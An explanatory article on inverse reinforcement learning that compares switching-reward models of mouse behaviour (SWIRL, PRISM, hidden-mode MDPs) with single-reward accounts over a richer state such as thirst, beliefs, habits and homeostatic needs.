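# Telling reward switching apart from richer state, memory and non-Markovian reward

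## How goals are inferred from behavior, and why a single simple reward can fail

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goals from its behavior. An observer records what a person, animal or robot does, assumes something about how it chooses, and looks for a reward function (a numerical score for situations and actions) that would produce that behavior under the assumption. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000, but economists had worked on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures and describe the largest published application they know of. It fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travelers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16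 to 24 percent.

Most IRL methods assume a single reward function that doesn't change over time. They also assume that reward depends only on the current situation, as Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) point out in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*. Behavior often seems to violate these assumptions. For example, a mouse may head for water, then for home, then for water again. Several explanations fit such reversals, and to choose among them we first need to know exactly what the standard model rules out.

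### The standard model

Most of this work rests on the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of repeated choice under uncertainty. Take a mouse in a corridor of five cells. Home is cell 1, at the left end, and a water port is in cell 5, at the right end. At each moment the mouse steps left or right. An MDP of this mouse consists of:

- states, meaning whatever the observer's model records about the situation at one moment (here, the cell the mouse occupies);
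- actions (here, left and right);
- transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a drink four steps away counts for about 0.66 of a drink now.

In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. A Markovian reward likewise depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state, not on the earlier history of states and actions. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, call such rewards the standard in reinforcement learning and prove that there are tasks no Markovian reward can express.

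A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state or, more generally, after each history. The agent seeks the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

Taken literally, this makes a poor model of a mouse. Rawat and Rust note that in a typical MDP exactly one action is best in each state, so a perfect maximizer never varies and a single wrong turn would refute the model. IRL researchers therefore usually assume a soft-optimal policy, which picks better actions more often but leaves every action some chance:

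$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the same soft rule afterwards. It solves a pair of equations that link each state to the states after it:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

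The number $\lambda$ sets how noisy the choices are. If going right from the middle cell is worth 2 and going left is worth 1, the mouse goes right 73 percent of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 98 percent of the time at $\lambda = 0.25$.

Economists and computer scientists explain the noise differently. In the economists' derivation, the agent always takes its best action, but which action is best varies with small influences on its reward that the observer cannot see. The usual derivation in machine learning gives the agent a bonus for randomizing, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, read as a way to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two derivations give the same policy when their scales match. An observer therefore cannot tell them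 apart from any record of states and actions.

### A mouse that turns both ways

Suppose an observer watches the mouse pass through the middle cell 200 times and sorts the passes by which end of the corridor the mouse visited last. The numbers are invented.

| End visited last | Went left | Went right |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 5 | 95 |
| Water | 95 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

An IRL analysis that treats the cell as the state uses only the bottom row. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the natural estimate of a policy as the share of visits to each state on which the agent chose each action. For the middle cell that share is one half. Under the soft-optimal rule, $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the ratio of two action probabilities equals the difference between the actions' long-run values. The ratio here is 1, so its logarithm is 0, and the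 observer concludes that the mouse is indifferent between left and right, even though it has a strong preference on every pass. A simulated mouse with the estimated policy would choose left or right with equal probability in the middle cell and turn back on half of its trips.

A different Markovian reward does not fix this. A reward at the water port alone makes going right the better action on every pass, including the 100 passes when the mouse had just come from the water. Equal rewards at both ends make left and right equally likely again. Any policy based on the cell alone must use the same probability of going right for all 200 passes, and one half fits them best.

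Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, used a simulation to test how well a single reward predicts behavior when goals switch. Their agent moved on a 5-by-5 grid and alternated between a home reward and a water reward. They fitted several models to 80 percent of its trajectories and tested them on the rest. The single-reward model predicted the agent's moves less well than all four models that allowed the reward to switch. This was expected, because Ke and colleagues had built the switching into the simulation. The result shows how a single reward fails when goals switch, but it doesn't establish whether real mice switch goals. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, describe the failure as conflating several objectives in one function. They also treat alternation between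 water and home in real mice as a change of goal.

### Whether the past matters once the state is known

The table conflicts with a basic consequence of the standard model. If the reward is fixed and Markovian, the state is fully recorded and the horizon is unlimited, then a soft-optimal policy depends only on the current state. Writing $h_t$ for the history before time $t$:

$$P(a_t \mid s_t, h_t) = P(a_t \mid s_t)$$

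The mouse may be standing in the middle cell on its way from home or on its way from the water. In both cases, each action leads to the same next cells with the same probabilities, the same future steps earn the same rewards, and the time ahead is unlimited. Every plan therefore has the same value, so $Q$ is the same, and the soft-optimal formula gives the same action probabilities. The argument also requires uniqueness, which Kang provides: with $\gamma$ below 1, the equations for $Q$ have a single solution, and only one set of action probabilities maximizes the soft objective.

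An observer can test these assumptions by holding the state fixed and checking whether the history still helps predict the action. If it does, at least one assumption is false, but the observer can't tell which from this test alone.

The test has two exceptions. The first is ties, which matter only for perfect maximizers. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) gives the textbook result that policies based on the current state "suffice" for optimality with discounted rewards, but other policies may do equally well. If left and right are worth the same, a perfect maximizer can go right after home and left after water without losing any reward. At the extreme, a constant reward makes all behavior optimal, a case that Cao and colleagues call pathological. Under the soft-optimal rule, actions of equal value must have equal probabilities regardless of what came before.

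Limited time is the other exception. Gleave and Toyer note that with a finite horizon the policy can depend on the time step. A mouse in cell 2 can reach home but not the water if it has two steps left, and can reach either if it has twenty, so it may act differently in the same cell at different times. Past locations carry information about how much time has passed, so an observer who ignores time can mistake this difference for an effect of the route. Adding the number of remaining steps to the state restores the rule.

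Outside these exceptions, researchers most often suspect that the recorded state is incomplete. *Chronos* (2026), a framework for robots that learn from demonstrations, describes tasks in which two histories end in the same view of the surroundings and the same body position, but the expert acts differently because it uses information missing from the record. The economists' derivation of the soft-optimal rule has a related weakness, because it assumes that the hidden influences on choice are drawn afresh at every step, given the state. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and attribute it to computational convenience. Thirst violates this assumption, since a mouse that is thirsty now will probably be thirsty a second later. The mouse's past locations then carry information about its thirst, so they help predict its next turn even though they don't directly affect the choice.

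The environment can also have memory. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) contrasts models in which history affects only the reward with models in which history changes the transitions. For example, if a water port stays dry for a while after each drink, the result of a poke depends on how recently the last drink was taken.

### The test on real mice

The corridor simplifies an experiment from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Each mouse spent seven hours alone in darkness with free access to a maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. Ten mice were short of water and could get it only from a port at one dead end, which gave at most one drop every 90 seconds. Another ten had water in their home cage.

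Rosenberg and colleagues tried to predict each mouse's next move at a junction from the places it had just visited, and measured the remaining uncertainty in bits. With three possible moves and no other information, the uncertainty is 1.585 bits. The best models reduced it to 1.237 bits on average, using histories about four places long. The team concluded that the current location and roughly the three before it strongly influence the choice. In the invented corridor data, knowing the last end visited reduces the uncertainty about the next turn from 1 bit to about 0.29.

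The past matters in this maze, but it is less clear that changing goals are the reason. The analysis covered only exploration, excluding direct runs to the water or the exit. The mice tended to keep going rather than turn back, and to alternate left and right turns. These biases were nearly identical in thirsty mice and mice with free water, so thirst is unlikely to explain them. Some of the effect may also arise because the data record the mouse's location but not the direction it faces. Adding heading to the state would absorb part of the dependence on the past.

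Not every dataset shows the effect. Ke and colleagues also studied mice wandering in an empty arena, where each state was a type of behavior such as grooming or sniffing. Letting the reward depend on the previous behavior as well as the current one made their predictions worse. They suspect this happened because they merged repeated behaviors when preparing the data, which blurred the timing. The choice of what to record as a state affects the result in both experiments.

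### Four accounts of the corridor mouse

Each of the following accounts gives up a different part of the standard model.

- The reward switched. A hidden mode selects which of several reward functions the mouse currently pursues, one centered on water and another on home.
- One fixed reward depends on thirst. Water is worth a lot to a thirsty mouse and little to a sated one, and the observer did not record thirst.
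- The mouse acts on memory or habit. Its reward is Markovian and unchanging, but its way of choosing carries past moves forward, for instance as a tendency to keep going in the same direction.
- The reward depends on which place the mouse visited last. Reaching the water pays off if the mouse has been home since its last drink, and reaching home pays off if it has drunk since it was last there.

The labyrinth data lend some support to several of these accounts. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) interprets thirsty mice as seeking the water port at first, then heading back toward the entrance once they have drunk enough. This fits the thirst account, although the interpretation comes from a model of switching rewards. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that the mice went on exploring after about 90 percent of their drinks, so real mice shuttle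 directly between water and home less often than the mouse in the corridor example. The turning biases fit the habit account. The port gives no water for a while after each drink, which gives the mouse a reason to leave, and Ke and colleagues use this to justify a reward that depends on history. Researchers often write such a reward as a reward machine, a small automaton that keeps track of past events. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) notes that several reward machines can make the same behavior optimal, so the reward is ambiguous even within this account.

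The choice among the accounts matters most when circumstances change. Cao and colleagues stress that imitating an agent in its current environment requires only its policy, whereas predicting its behavior in a changed environment may require its actual reward. If someone moves the water port, or lets the mouse drink its fill before it enters the corridor, the observer needs to know what drove the earlier turns to predict the new ones.

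The choice also affects what an observer can conclude about values. Economists use inferred rewards to judge who would gain from untried policies. In one example described by Rawat and Rust, researchers inferred Danish consumers' preferences for cars under a very high tax on new ones, and calculated that a lower car tax combined with a higher gasoline tax would leave most citizens better off. That conclusion depends on having inferred the right reward. Similarly, the mouse's trip home could mean that it has stopped wanting water, that it has had enough for now, or only that it tends to keep walking in the same direction.

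## The view that the goal itself switches

On the switching account, a mouse turns for home because its hidden mode has changed, and with it the goal, from water to home. Ke and colleagues motivate the idea with a hungry mouse that rushes toward the scent of food and, after eating, looks for a quiet spot to rest. They treat a long recording of such an animal as a series of shorter decision problems, each with its own goal.

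This view rests partly on evidence that animals change their behavior abruptly. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues reported in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2022 that mice alternate between discrete strategies when making perceptual decisions, and the later papers on switching-reward models all cite this result. A strategy is not quite a goal, though, since a mouse that attends to a stimulus for a while and then starts guessing may want the same reward throughout. The finding therefore supports abrupt changes of policy more directly than abrupt changes of reward.

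Switching-reward models are also easy to interpret. A fitted reward function assigns a number to each place, producing a map that might, for example, peak at the water port. Sheng and colleagues value such maps because they indicate which objective an animal was pursuing at each moment, as well as what it did. The models also predict held-out behavior (data not used for fitting) better than a single memoryless reward does.

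### A decision process with a hidden mode

The formal basis is the hidden-mode Markov decision process. It has the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, and adds:

- a finite set of modes $z$;
- a reward function $r_z(s,a)$ for each mode;
- a switching rule $P(z' \mid z)$, the probability that mode $z'$ follows mode $z$.

At each step the animal acts on $\pi_z$, the soft-optimal policy for its current mode. The environment then moves it to the next state, and the mode either stays the same or changes. Researchers compute each $\pi_z$ as if its mode would last forever. The probability of a record of $T$ steps, together with the modes behind it, is a product of these parts:

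$$P(z_{1:T}, s_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) = P(z_1)\,P(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{z_t}(a_t \mid s_t) \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t)$$

For the corridor mouse, the reward would be in cell 5 in the water mode and in cell 1 in the home mode. If the mouse usually switches modes on reaching an end, it will usually move right from the middle cell after visiting home and left after visiting the water. This requires a switching rule that depends on location as well as the current mode, $P(z' \mid z, s)$, which some of the models below allow.

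### Estimating the rewards without seeing the modes

An observer who knew the modes could fit each reward by ordinary IRL, and one who knew the rewards could infer the modes. An observer who knows neither can use expectation-maximization (EM), which starts from a guess at the rewards and the switching rule and then repeats three steps.

1. Infer the mode probabilities. For every moment $t$, the observer computes $w_t(z)$, the probability of mode $z$ given the whole record, including later moves. Suppose the rest of the record gives the water mode a probability of 0.6 when the mouse is in the middle cell. Suppose also that the mouse goes right there with probability 0.95 in the water mode and 0.05 in the home mode. If it goes right, the probability of the water mode rises to $0.57/(0.57+0.02)$, or about 0.97.
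2. Refit each reward. For each mode, the observer looks for the reward that maximizes $\sum_t w_t(z) \log \pi_z(a_t \mid s_t)$. The rightward move above counts almost fully toward the water reward and barely toward the home reward.
3. Refit the switching rule. If the rule is memoryless, the new $P(z' \mid z)$ is the expected number of switches from $z$ to $z'$ divided by the expected number of steps in $z$.

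The second step takes the most work because every candidate reward creates a new planning problem. Ke and colleagues adjust the rewards gradually, solving the planning problem again after each adjustment. Sheng and colleagues take a shortcut by calculating the differences in long-run value from the action probabilities, then solving a set of linear equations to recover each reward.

A round of exact EM never lowers the likelihood of the observed behavior, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is only locally best. The observer also has to choose the number of modes in advance. The procedure returns the modes as numbered maps, and a person names them "water" or "home" afterwards.

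### How the switching rule developed

Early work on IRL left open whether behavior that no single reward explains might still have "locally consistent" rewards in particular regions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015), Nguyen, Low and Jaillet addressed this question with a model in which switches between rewards already depended on the current state. They fitted the model to GPS traces of 59 Singapore taxis with the same origin and destination, and let the taxi's speed influence the switches. One of the two recovered rewards favored driving directly to the destination, and the other favored detours along particular roads. Drivers in the detour mode tended to stay in it at low speed and leave it at high speed, while drivers in the direct mode hardly ever switched.

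Nguyen and colleagues also argued that their model does not reduce to one with a single reward. Drivers discover the conditions that trigger a switch only when they reach them, so they cannot take the switching rule into account when planning. They have to plan for each reward separately and change plans on the way. But the model's motivating example, a driver on the way to lunch who leaves the highway because a toll has come into effect, also fits a fixed goal. The driver may have wanted a quick, cheap trip all along and changed route after learning the price.

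In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward drift instead of jump. They wrote it as a weighted sum of a few fixed maps:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s)$$

Each $u_k$ is a map of rewards over places, and its weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ changes gradually over time. Ashwood and colleagues made the change gradual because thirst, hunger and fatigue change slowly compared with individual decisions. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers reward weights that vary over time. In 200 short maze runs by thirsty mice, Ashwood and colleagues found a water map and a home map, and home became the more rewarding place about six seconds into a run. They attribute the change to satiation and fatigue. Six seconds is quick for either, and the water port gives only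 a drop at a time, so the change could also be explained by the port being empty once the mouse has drunk.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, by Zhu and colleagues, returned to discrete modes, with the memoryless rule $P(z' \mid z)$. They simulated an agent that sometimes gave up its goal on hitting a barrier. The drifting model tracked these switches poorly, even when they let its weights change much faster. Their discrete model also predicted real mice in the maze better, and they concluded that the animals' motivation changes in steps. However, in the simulation, their method did better even when both models had a single fixed reward, which they credit to solving for the reward more accurately. The result in mice may therefore partly reflect the solver.

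Ke and colleagues made two changes to the memoryless model and called the result SWIRL, for switching IRL. First, they let the switching rule depend on location again. A mouse that has just drunk and is still near the port will probably look for something else, while a mouse far from the port may be thirsty again. Second, they let the reward within each mode depend on the last few places the mouse visited as well as its current one, so SWIRL combines a switching reward with a non-Markovian one.

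The most recent version is PRISM, in which Sheng and colleagues replace the switching rule with a recurrent neural network. The network keeps a running summary of the record and gives a probability for each mode at every step. This lets the switches depend on experience that builds up over a long time, such as fatigue, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a history length. SWIRL needs far more computation as histories get longer. With a history of two places in a 127-node maze, it already has $127^2 = 16{,}129$ augmented states.

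### The labyrinth study

The main test of these models uses the seven-hour recordings that Rosenberg and colleagues made of ten thirsty mice. The maze's junctions and dead ends make up its 127 nodes. Earlier analyses had used short, similar runs of about 20 steps. Ke and colleagues instead cut the raw record into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each, fitted their models to 80 percent of them and tested the models on the rest. They compared four variants:

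| | Reward depends on current node | Reward depends on current and previous node |
|---|---|---|
| Switching ignores location | I-1 | I-2 |
| Switching depends on location | S-1 | S-2 |

I-1 corresponds to Zhu and colleagues' model, and S-1 corresponds to Nguyen and colleagues' model. Location-dependent switching and history in the reward both improved the held-out fit, and Ke and colleagues adopted S-2, which has both. S-2 also divided the record more sensibly. Visits to the port came near the end of water segments, and visits to the entrance usually came at the end of home segments. The other variants switched modes more rapidly and produced some water segments in which the mouse never reached the port. Ke and colleagues did not give the model the locations of the port or the entrance.

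Ke and colleagues settled on three modes, named water, home and explore. The water map has a high reward at the port, and the home map has one at the entrance. The explore map spreads its reward over the rest of the maze but also includes the port. On a scale from 0 to 1, arriving at the port from elsewhere is worth 0.7 in this mode. For a mouse already there, leaving is worth 1.0 and staying only 0.4, which makes sense given the port's 90-second delay between drops. The 0.7 suggests that "explore" is only a rough name, since the mouse still wants to visit the port in this mode. Adding a fourth mode mainly split the explore mode into two similar ones.

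Rewards that depended on three or four places predicted held-out moves better than S-2 did, and four places worked best. Ke and colleagues suggest that the mice rely on memory because they don't know the whole maze. The longer histories hardly changed the segments and reward maps, which is evidence for the modes. If the modes had only been making up for a few steps of missing memory, adding that memory should have altered them more.

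Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on the same 238 trajectories, also with three modes. Its held-out log-likelihood was -0.65, compared with -0.73 for S-2 (closer to zero is better). If these are natural logarithms per move, the typical probability assigned to the mouse's actual move was 52 percent with PRISM and 48 percent with S-2. The recovered modes were again water, home and explore.

This comparison may be unfair to SWIRL. PRISM's network uses the current node and the current action to assign probabilities to the modes, so it can favor a mode that makes that action likely. SWIRL's score rates each action using only the record up to that point. If Sheng and colleagues computed the held-out score with the same network inputs as in training, part of PRISM's advantage comes from already having the action it is supposed to predict.

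The scores don't single out three modes either. The held-out log-likelihood was -0.87 with one reward, and rose to -0.76 with two modes, -0.65 with three, -0.59 with four, -0.55 with five and -0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues chose three partly because the gains shrink from four onward, and partly because the task has two obvious goals, plus exploration. They also warn that extra modes split the record into pieces that nobody can name. It is reasonable to describe behavior with modes that are easy to name, but their being easy to name is weak evidence for how many drives a mouse has.

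### Mice with no task

Ke and colleagues also applied SWIRL to the mice in the empty arena, using 159 trajectories of 300 steps each. The state was one of nine common behaviors, and the action was the choice of the next one. Both variants with a memoryless reward predicted held-out behavior better than both variants whose reward depended on history. Letting the switching rule depend on the current behavior also improved prediction. They conclude that these data show only Markovian dependence, though they had doubts about how they had prepared the data.

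They chose five modes for this dataset. Two strongly reward pausing, and these became more common late in the recordings, as the mice slowed down. In two other modes, the inferred rewards correlated with dopamine levels in the mice's brains, at 0.40 and 0.48. These correlations are moderate, but they are among the few pieces of evidence for switching rewards that come from outside the behavior.

On the arena data, all four variants of SWIRL also predicted behavior better than an autoregressive hidden Markov model, which has modes but no rewards. Each mode in that model has its own probabilities for the next behavior. The result is weaker evidence than it seems that the mice switch goals and not just habits, because a reward that can take any value for each state and action can reproduce any set of switching habits. If a habit $\pi_z(a \mid s)$ gives every action some chance, and the reward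 is set to $r_z(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_z(a \mid s)$, then the long-run value $V$ is zero in every state and the soft-optimal policy is the habit itself. The simplest variant of SWIRL and the model without rewards can therefore describe the same behavior, so a difference between their scores reflects how the researchers fitted them.

### From better fit to switching goals

A switching model could outperform a single memoryless reward because of unrecorded thirst or memory, even if the goal never switched. To favor switching over these alternatives, a study has to compare the switching model with one fixed reward over a richer state. The following table shows what information the single-reward baselines could use.

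| Study | Data | Information available to a single reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Taxi trips | Road segment, with one reward per trip |
| Ashwood and colleagues | Labyrinth | Current node |
| Zhu and colleagues | Labyrinth | Current node |
| Zhu and colleagues | Choice between two spouts | Last three choices and outcomes |
| Ke and colleagues | Labyrinth | Current node and action |
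| Sheng and colleagues | Labyrinth | Current node and action |

None of the labyrinth baselines included the time since the last drink, although researchers could estimate it from visits to the port. Ke and colleagues varied the number of modes from two to five and the length of history from one place to four, but they never combined a longer history with a single mode. A baseline that divided the time since the last drink into ten intervals would take little compute, because it would have 1,270 augmented states, far fewer than the 16,129 in S-2. In the taxi study, speed could likewise influence the switches between rewards, but no baseline had a single reward that depended on speed.

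The drifting model comes close to being a richer-state model. Ashwood and colleagues used the same weights for every run, so the reward is a fixed function of an augmented state, made up of the node and the number of seconds since the run began. The model's advantage over an unchanging map could equally come from including time in the state.

The two-spout experiment is the exception in the table. Nine thirsty mice chose repeatedly between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The water moved to the other spout once a mouse had completed at least 20 trials and was choosing correctly on 75 percent of recent trials. Zhu and colleagues defined the state as the mouse's recent choices and their outcomes. With a single reward, three trials of history predicted held-out choices best. Models with longer histories overfitted because the number of states grows fourfold with each added trial. Allowing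 several modes over the same three-trial state improved prediction substantially.

This is better evidence than anything from the labyrinth, because the single reward had some memory. It still doesn't isolate switching goals. A mode can persist for many trials, so it carries information from before the three-trial window. A compact summary of older trials, such as a running average of recent success, might do the same with one reward. The modes also look more like ways of choosing than different goals. Zhu and colleagues named them exploitation, disengaged and exploration, and the mice chose correctly on 86, 64 and 56 percent of trials in them, respectively. In the exploration mode, a mouse tends to change sides whether or not its last choice brought water.

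Interpretable modes can also appear when the goal stays the same. Sheng and colleagues applied PRISM to recordings of people steering a robot arm, and with four modes it separated approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. They interpret changes between these modes as switches between goals. But a person who wants to move an object has to reach for it, grasp it and carry it, so the modes may equally be stages of a single plan.

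The clearest example of the problem is a simulation that Sheng and colleagues built to show what a memoryless switching rule misses. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid starts out heading for a goal in one corner and may give up and return to its starting point. A hidden counter $c$ tracks its frustration, starting at zero and rising by one each time the agent meets a barrier. The probability of switching is $\min\{0.15c,\ 0.9\}$, and the counter resets after a switch. PRISM had the best held-out fit over 1,024 simulated trajectories, though the memoryless model fit almost as well. Sheng and colleagues also measured how far each recovered policy fell short under the agent's true reward, and they report that PRISM had the smallest error for both goals. However, their appendix shows that a single-reward method had a smaller error than PRISM for the goal-seeking policy (2.06 against 2.40). PRISM had the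 smaller error for the policy of giving up (5.60 against 6.74).

Sheng and colleagues call the switching in this simulation strictly non-Markovian. That is true if the state contains only the agent's position and mode. If the state also contains the counter, the next position, mode and count depend only on the current ones and the action. The switching probability stops rising at a count of six, so the counter needs only seven values. With 25 positions and two modes, this gives 350 augmented states. A single fixed reward over these states assigns the same scores as the original two:

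$$R\big((s,z,c),a\big) = r_z(s,a)$$

In this description the agent's reward never changes, and frustration is part of its situation, much as thirst is for a mouse. The two descriptions differ in how the agent plans. An agent that maximized the fixed reward would take its future frustration into account, whereas the simulated agent pursues each goal as if it would never give up.

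## The view that one fixed goal operates through needs, beliefs and habits

Putting frustration into the state, as in the last example, replaces two goals with one that never changes. Researchers can treat many apparent changes of goal the same way, and some economists think they should do so by default. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people." When behavior changes, they want economists to look for a change in prices or incomes, broadly understood, before concluding that people want something new.

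The corridor mouse's thirst or its knowledge of the water port may have changed, and the recorded state includes neither. The mouse may also just be continuing in the direction it was already going.

### Needs and stocks

Stigler and Becker start from a remark by the economist Alfred Marshall, that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. They reply that people don't want hours of listening as such. People want the appreciation of music, $M$, which they produce from listening time $t$ and a stock of skill $S$:

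$$U = U(M, Z), \qquad M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \dots, E_j)$$

Here $j$ is the period, $Z$ is everything else the person consumes and $E$ is education. Stigler and Becker call $S$ consumption capital, meaning past consumption that changes what present consumption yields. The utility function $U$ stays the same throughout.

Suppose that appreciation equals time multiplied by skill, $S$, and that an hour is worth $20 to the listener. A beginner with $S = 1$ needs an hour, worth $20, for each unit of appreciation. When practice has raised $S$ to 2, a unit takes half an hour and costs $10. The listener consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper.

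Whether listening time also rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If a 1 percent fall in price raises consumption by about $\varepsilon$ percent, hours are proportional to $S^{\varepsilon - 1}$ in this example. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, doubling skill raises listening time by 41 percent. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, doubling skill cuts listening time by 29 percent, though the listener still enjoys more music.

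The example leaves out one part of the theory. Listening today also builds skill for later, so Stigler and Becker subtract from today's price the value of the time this skill will save. This gives young people an extra reason to listen, which shrinks as they have fewer years left to use the skill.

With heroin, the commodity is euphoria, and past euphoria instead lowers the stock that produces it. If the stock halves and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the user takes 41 percent more heroin and gets 29 percent less euphoria. Stigler and Becker conclude that heroin use grows because demand for euphoria responds weakly to price. People usually assume that addiction causes the weak response. A user who foresees the damage will take less when young, or never start. Economists have since tested whether addicts look ahead like this.

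Stigler and Becker's consumers have a constant reward for music appreciation and euphoria, but their reward for an hour of listening or a dose of heroin depends on their past. An observer who recorded only hours and doses would infer a growing desire for both. The claim that tastes are stable therefore depends on describing what people want as appreciation and euphoria rather than as hours and doses.

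Bodily needs are easier to measure than skill in appreciating music. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the body's regulation of quantities such as temperature and glucose. Each regulated quantity $h_i$ has a set point $h_i^*$, its ideal level. The animal's drive is its distance from the set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

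$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

$H_t$ is the list of current levels and $K_t$ is the effect of the outcome on each. Keramati and Gutkin choose $n > m > 1$, so food is worth more to a hungrier animal and one strong need reduces the value of satisfying another. The animal also avoids risk, because rare large deviations are worse than frequent small ones.

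To apply this to the corridor mouse, suppose it loses warmth while away from home. Take $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, and let a drink or a spell at home change the relevant level by one unit. The units are invented.

| Water deficit | Warmth deficit | Reward for a drink | Reward for warming up at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.06 | 4.9 |
| 0 | 2 | -0.1 | 3.0 |

Under the same formula, the mouse heads for the water in the first row and for home in the second. In the last row, another drink would take it past its set point, so drinking is slightly punishing. Warming up from a deficit of 2 is worth ten times as much there as in the first row, where the mouse is thirsty.

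Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal with this reward has a single goal in a stronger sense. If it discounts the future, then collecting the most reward is the same as staying as close as possible to the set points. In discrete time, the proof is a rearrangement of the sum:

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(D_t - D_{t+1}\big) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

The mouse can't change its starting drive $D_0$, so it gets the most reward by minimizing the discounted sum of later drives. Without discounting, total reward would depend only on the starting and final drives, so a mouse could become dangerously dehydrated without losing reward, as long as it recovered in the end.

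An older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model shows how need and reward can be separated. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, into the mouth for one group and directly into the stomach for the other. The first group took up the yellow key, then pecked less as they filled up. The second group never took to it. Other groups received water by both routes in different proportions, and when they stopped depended only on the total amount. Keramati and Gutkin explain these results with a model in which the animal estimates from taste how much an outcome will reduce its need, while the need itself changes with the water it actually receives. A switching model could describe the same stopping as a move out of the water mode, but it doesn't require that move to depend on the total amount of water.

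Thirst is also the natural explanation for some labyrinth results. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu and colleagues labeled two of their modes "thirsty" and "tired," which are needs rather than goals. Thirst could explain why a mouse gradually loses interest in the port over several hours, but it explains less well why a mouse leaves after a single drop.

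### Beliefs

A mouse that has just emptied the port has a reason to leave even if it is as thirsty as before. It can't see when the port refills, so it has to judge from experience when to come back. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent gets observations $o$ that carry only some information about the state. It can summarize them in a belief, the probability it gives to each possible state after everything it has observed and done:

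$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$$

After each action and observation, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the new observation. The expected reward for an action, $\sum_s b_t(s)\, r(s,a)$, also depends on the past only through the belief. The belief is therefore an augmented state. An agent with a fixed Markovian reward and an unlimited horizon can plan over its beliefs just as an ordinary agent plans over places. The agent will seem to act on its history to an observer who records only places.

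*Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* describes a task in which animals can look for rewards at two sites. Only one site is active at a time, it doesn't give a reward on every attempt, and the sites may swap after each attempt. Suppose the active site gives a reward on 80 percent of attempts and the sites swap after 10 percent of them. Just after a reward, the animal should give its current site a 90 percent chance of being active on the next attempt. One failure lowers this to 61 percent, and a second lowers it to 29 percent, so the other site is then more likely to be active. The chance would also be 90 percent after ten rewards in a row, because a single reward already proves that the site was active. An animal that averaged its recent rewards would stay longer after ten rewards than after one.

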